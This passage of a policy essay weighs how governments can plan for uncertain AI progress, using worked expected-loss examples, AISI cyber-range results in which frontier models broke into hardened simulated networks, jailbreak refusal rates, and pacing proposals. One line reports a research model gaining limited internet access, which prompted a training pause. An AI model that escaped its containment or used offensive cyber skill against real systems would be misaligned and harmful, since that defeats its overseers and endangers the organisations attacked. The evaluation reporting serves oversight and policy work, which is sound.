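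|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Loss with the tuned plan | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Loss with the hedged plan | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The expected losses are

tuned plan: 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.75

hedged plan: 0.25 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 8 = 4.75

The hedge has a lower expected loss than the tuned plan, even though continued progress is twice as likely as either alternative and the tuned plan is perfect for it. The hedge's loss is 2 higher under slow progress and 3 higher under continued progress, but 12 lower under fast progress.

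The answer changes if fast progress is less likely. Keep slow progress at 25% and call the chance of fast progress f, which leaves 0.75 − f for continued progress. The hedge is better when

12f > 2 × 0.25 + 3 × (0.75 − f)

or when f is above about 18%. Even the sceptical Ege Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is above that. A threshold that comes from invented losses can't settle a real decision, but it does show that a sceptic about fast progress could still have good reason to hedge.

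A government that distrusts all the probabilities can compare regrets instead. Regret is the loss from the chosen plan minus the loss from the best plan for the future that occurs. If progress is fast, the hedged plan is best, with a loss of 8, while the tuned plan loses 20, so the tuned plan's regret is 12. The hedged plan's largest regret is only 3, which occurs if progress continues. This method works for scenarios without probabilities, such as the British ones. However, it gives a far-fetched future as much weight as a likely one.

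Both results depend on the assumed losses. The two expected losses would be equal if, under fast progress, the tuned plan lost 16 instead of 20 or the hedge lost 12 instead of 8. Economists disagree so widely about what highly capable AI would do to growth and wages that nobody can estimate such losses to within a fifth. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, but they rate specific dates and economic forecasts as weak ones, and a government would need those to fill in a table like this.

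### Which decisions can wait

A government can make some decisions early and postpone others, depending on how long each takes to have an effect and how hard it is to undo. The lead times below are rough and vary between countries.

| Decision | Lead time | How easy it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Power and chips | Up to two years for a fast-built large site, often longer for a grid connection | Power stays useful; chips lose value within a few years |
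| Testing capacity | About five months for one hard cyber test, longer to train staff | Easy, because testers can move to other systems |
| Cyber defence | Days for an update, years to replace old systems | Rarely worth reversing |
| Education | Three years or more for a degree | Slow, because graduates keep the training they had |
| Income support | Years to legislate for and set up | Possible, though unpopular |
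| Law | Over three years for the EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | Hard to repeal, easier to amend |

Testing capacity is the easiest case because it is cheap compared with a data centre and would be useful whether progress was slow or fast. Cyber defence is similar, since a hospital that replaces an insecure system is also safer from human hackers.

The table combines power and chips into one decision, but a government that is unsure how fast AI will progress could build the power supply first and order the chips as late as possible. If demand for AI fell short of projections, factories and electric cars could use the new grid connections, while ageing chips would be worth very little.

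Education is harder to plan. A student who starts a three-year degree in autumn 2027 will finish in 2030. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow about 500-fold during the degree. No ministry can say which tasks will still need people by then, so training large numbers of students for a narrow set of tasks would be unwise. Closing courses because AI seems likely to take over the work is risky for the same reason.

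Governments can wait until unemployment rises before paying out more income support, because the rise is easy to observe. Sarma and colleagues point out that preparation has to start earlier, since retraining schemes, portable benefits and funding for more generous unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. A parliament could pass the law now and have the payments begin when unemployment crosses a set level. Sarma and colleagues would also maintain support for research and skills whatever the latest forecast, because stopping and restarting such programmes is expensive.

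A government can safely wait to act if the warning will come before it needs to start preparing. The amount of warning it can expect varies by field, and the best measurements come from cyber security.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks on which a model attempts a whole attack, from finding a way in to taking control. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

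In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, but The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

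These ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI predicted in April that undefended tests would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. It built harder tests, including Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many recommended security practices. Nobody planted a weakness for the model to find. The model starts without login details for the company's systems. To win, it must obtain the scrambled form of the research systems administrator's password.

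On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and its GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

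*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and one Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. On the other hand, a larger budget or a skilled person steering the model might have produced better results. The test therefore does not show how the models would do against a company with an alert security team.

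The timing matters more for planning than these details. About seven months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the tests in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardened network. An organisation that reacted in April by starting a two-year replacement of its old systems would have been less than a third of the way through by then. AISI needed five months to build a range, but two models solved it the first time AISI tested them, so it gave no lasting measure of success rates.

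The public had no warning. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI launched the model within days, and AISI published its results about two weeks later. Customers get a version with safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent, someone who tried ten tricks would have a 59% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts would be related. OpenAI also monitors risky accounts and applies stricter limits to them.

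No company oversees open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In tests from 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber skills, and AISI has found smaller gaps since. If the 2025 lag holds, open models would match Mythos Preview's April performance between October 2026 and February 2027, and would solve Zero Energy between May and September 2027. AISI cautions that its results may not show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. Even so, these dates are a reasonable basis for deciding how quickly to act.

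Real attacks have followed on a similar timescale. In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were finding far more weaknesses, but that experts had not seen a matching rise in the number that attackers exploited. Three weeks later the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

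The rise therefore began about three months after the Five Eyes alert, and the public heard about it some two months after that. The attackers largely relied on cheap open models, existing hacking software and familiar weaknesses, so the rise doesn't show frontier abilities reaching criminals. It does show the risk of waiting for observed harm, because officials had two months less to respond than the date of the first attacks would suggest, unless they knew privately. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, which is about as long as it takes to build a large data centre and probably less than it takes to modernise a water company.

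### Planning for the worst

One response to short warning times is to prepare for the hardest case in advance. Chorev and Predd (2025) argue for this in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, using examples from foreign policy. American officials could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But they mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those trends could take, and had to rebuild their strategies in a hurry. Chorev and Predd expect that some measures that seem unnecessary today will look obvious in hindsight.

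Sarma and colleagues add that preparations for a demanding future often help in easier ones. An agency that has rehearsed its response to an AI system attacking the power grid will also cope better with a human attack or a storm. Blame is also easy to assign after a disaster that nobody prepared for.

The harms of preparing too much are harder to see, partly because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that large companies can afford but start-ups can't, power concentrated in a few laboratories by barriers to open models, and rules that hold back the use of AI for defence. The argument for preparing also sets no clear limit on spending, because a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely, can justify almost any amount.

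It also isn't always clear which case is worst. For a finance ministry, it might be a stall in AI progress just after the country has borrowed heavily to build data centres, while for a security agency it is runaway progress. Spending less on infrastructure would reduce the harm from a stall but might leave the country weaker in a runaway.

The case for planning around outcomes other than the middle projection depends on the kind of plan. A contingency plan costs a few salaries and some exercises, and a government can write one for a stall in AI progress and another for runaway progress. A permanent restriction on AI development imposes losses every year, however AI progresses. Chorev and Predd's historical examples make a strong case for contingency plans but a much weaker one for permanent restrictions, because the failures they describe were failures to think ahead.

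### Building general resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, favor resilience, which means making society better at absorbing shocks, over limiting who can have powerful models. They argue that limits concentrate the technology in a few companies, so a failure at one of them could affect everyone.

According to Martin, the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses used in recent attacks was new. Organisations that install security updates, control access and keep good logs will therefore stop many of these attacks without knowing which model the attacker used. AI also helps defenders fix weaknesses. Large technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update, and the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in one month.

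Zero Energy is evidence on the other side, because two models broke in even though its builders had followed many of the practices the advice recommends. But AISI's test had no team to notice the attack and respond, and whether good basic security is still enough depends largely on such a team. AISI has planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would test the resilience argument much better.

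Defenders may also be slower to use AI. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported a warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A defender's AI that shuts down the wrong server may stop a hospital from working, while an attacker whose AI makes a mistake can usually try again. If this imbalance lasts, better AI will help attackers first, and maintaining the same level of resilience will cost more each year.

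National resilience is expensive because it has to cover thousands of organisations with old computer systems, most of which would have to pay for improvements themselves. The NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" for the present exposure. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), its response to the Zero Energy results, the agency told all organisations that the progress of frontier models had changed the risks they face. Chief executives still have to find the money, and will get no visible return if no attack comes.

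### Acting on triggers

A government could avoid much of this expense by deciding in advance what evidence would make it act, then waiting for that evidence. Take the invented example again, and add a plan that follows the tuned one unless a trigger gives warning of fast progress. Monitoring costs 1 in every future. With probability w, the warning comes in time, and the loss under fast progress falls from 20 to 8. The expected loss is

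0.25 × (3 + 1) + 0.5 × (0 + 1) + 0.25 × (20 − 12w + 1) = 6.75 − 3w

This is lower than the hedged plan's 4.75 only if w is above two-thirds. With a less reliable trigger, the government would do better to hedge from the start. The formula leaves out false alarms, which would raise the required reliability.

Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. They doubt that "trip wires" with automatic responses would work. AI has already passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They would use indicators to organise regular discussion, without committing anyone to a response.

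Their software trigger shows why an automatic response is risky. METR's November estimate for the best model was about a working week. If that doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach two weeks in March 2027 and three weeks in May. But the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so AI may have reached two weeks already. A government would also have to decide whether a 50% success rate counts as completing a project "on its own".

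A trigger also needs a measure that stays informative as models improve. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, July 2026) described models becoming too capable for cyber tests a few weeks before a US deadline for new testing standards. Once two of the strongest models scored 100% on Zero Energy, the success rate could no longer distinguish them. Their costs still differed, with a median run costing $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A threshold based on the cost of a successful attack could therefore remain useful for longer than one based on whether the attack succeeds. Cost is also closer to what a criminal would care about.

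The EU's AI Act already includes a trigger based on training compute. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk and faces extra obligations. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and unlike a benchmark score, it has no maximum. But its relation to capability keeps changing. Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold in 2025, and better algorithms let smaller models do what once took large ones. A fixed threshold therefore ends up covering many unremarkable models and missing some capable small ones. The Commission can change the threshold, which makes the law more flexible than most.

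Sarma and colleagues' trigger for AI research depends on evidence that only AI companies have. Even METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, had to publish its assessment without much of that evidence. A government could require access by law, but its officials would need the skill to interpret the evidence and the independence to report it.

The independence of government testing is in doubt in the United States. Officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In August, the administration also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If the thresholds are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed one or whether officials have changed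 it.

Even a perfect trigger helps only with measures that can be completed within the warning period. Seven months is enough to build another cyber range, install urgent updates or release money from an existing fund, but not to train engineers, connect a new site to the grid or pass a complicated law. Triggers therefore work best alongside slower preparations made in advance. A parliament that has already created emergency powers or a compensation scheme can start using them within weeks.

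### When policy changes the forecast

The invented example treats the chance of fast progress as fixed, but governments and companies can change it, and so can forecasts. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips became an industry-wide target because firms believed they would fall behind their competitors if they didn't keep pace with it. Sarma and colleagues expect AI forecasts to work similarly. A forecast of rapid progress attracts money and staff, which makes rapid progress more likely, and it may also persuade a government to intervene.

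In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". It would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control.

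Assuming that progress stops completely during such a wait gives a rough upper limit on its effect. If the time horizon doubles every 110 days, a 90-day stop would leave it about 1.8 times shorter than it would otherwise have been, which is within the measurement error for a single model. Six such waits by the end of 2030 would delay progress by 12 to 18 months. The true delay would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the older model and new data centres would keep opening.

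OpenAI has already paused for shorter periods. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's "Managing frontier AI risk". In August it had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. Eleven days is a tenth of a doubling, or about 7% on the time horizon, which is too little for forecasters to notice in the data. But the pause set a precedent for a leading developer stopping and restarting, so it is now a little less safe for a forecast to assume that nobody slows down.

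Pacing changes the arithmetic of the invented example in a way that is easy to get wrong. Suppose the hedged plan includes a pacing law that cuts the chance of fast progress from 25% to 15% and raises the chance of continued progress to 60%. The hedged plan's expected loss falls to

0.25 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.15 × 8 = 4.25

A government that drops its safeguards because the forecast has improved may undo the improvement. Here, the hedge's pacing law lowers the chance of fast progress from 25% to 15%. That is below the 18% threshold, and the tuned plan's expected loss at those odds is only 3.75, which could be read as a case for dropping the hedge. But without the pacing law, the chance of fast progress returns to 25% and the tuned plan's expected loss rises to 5.75.

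Few countries can influence the odds this much. The United States could, since most of the leading developers are American, though its government's talk of a race makes it harder to slow down without an agreement with China. Britain and most EU members have little direct control over the pace of AI progress. They can test models, argue for international rules and prepare for the consequences, but when they budget, they have to take that pace largely as given.
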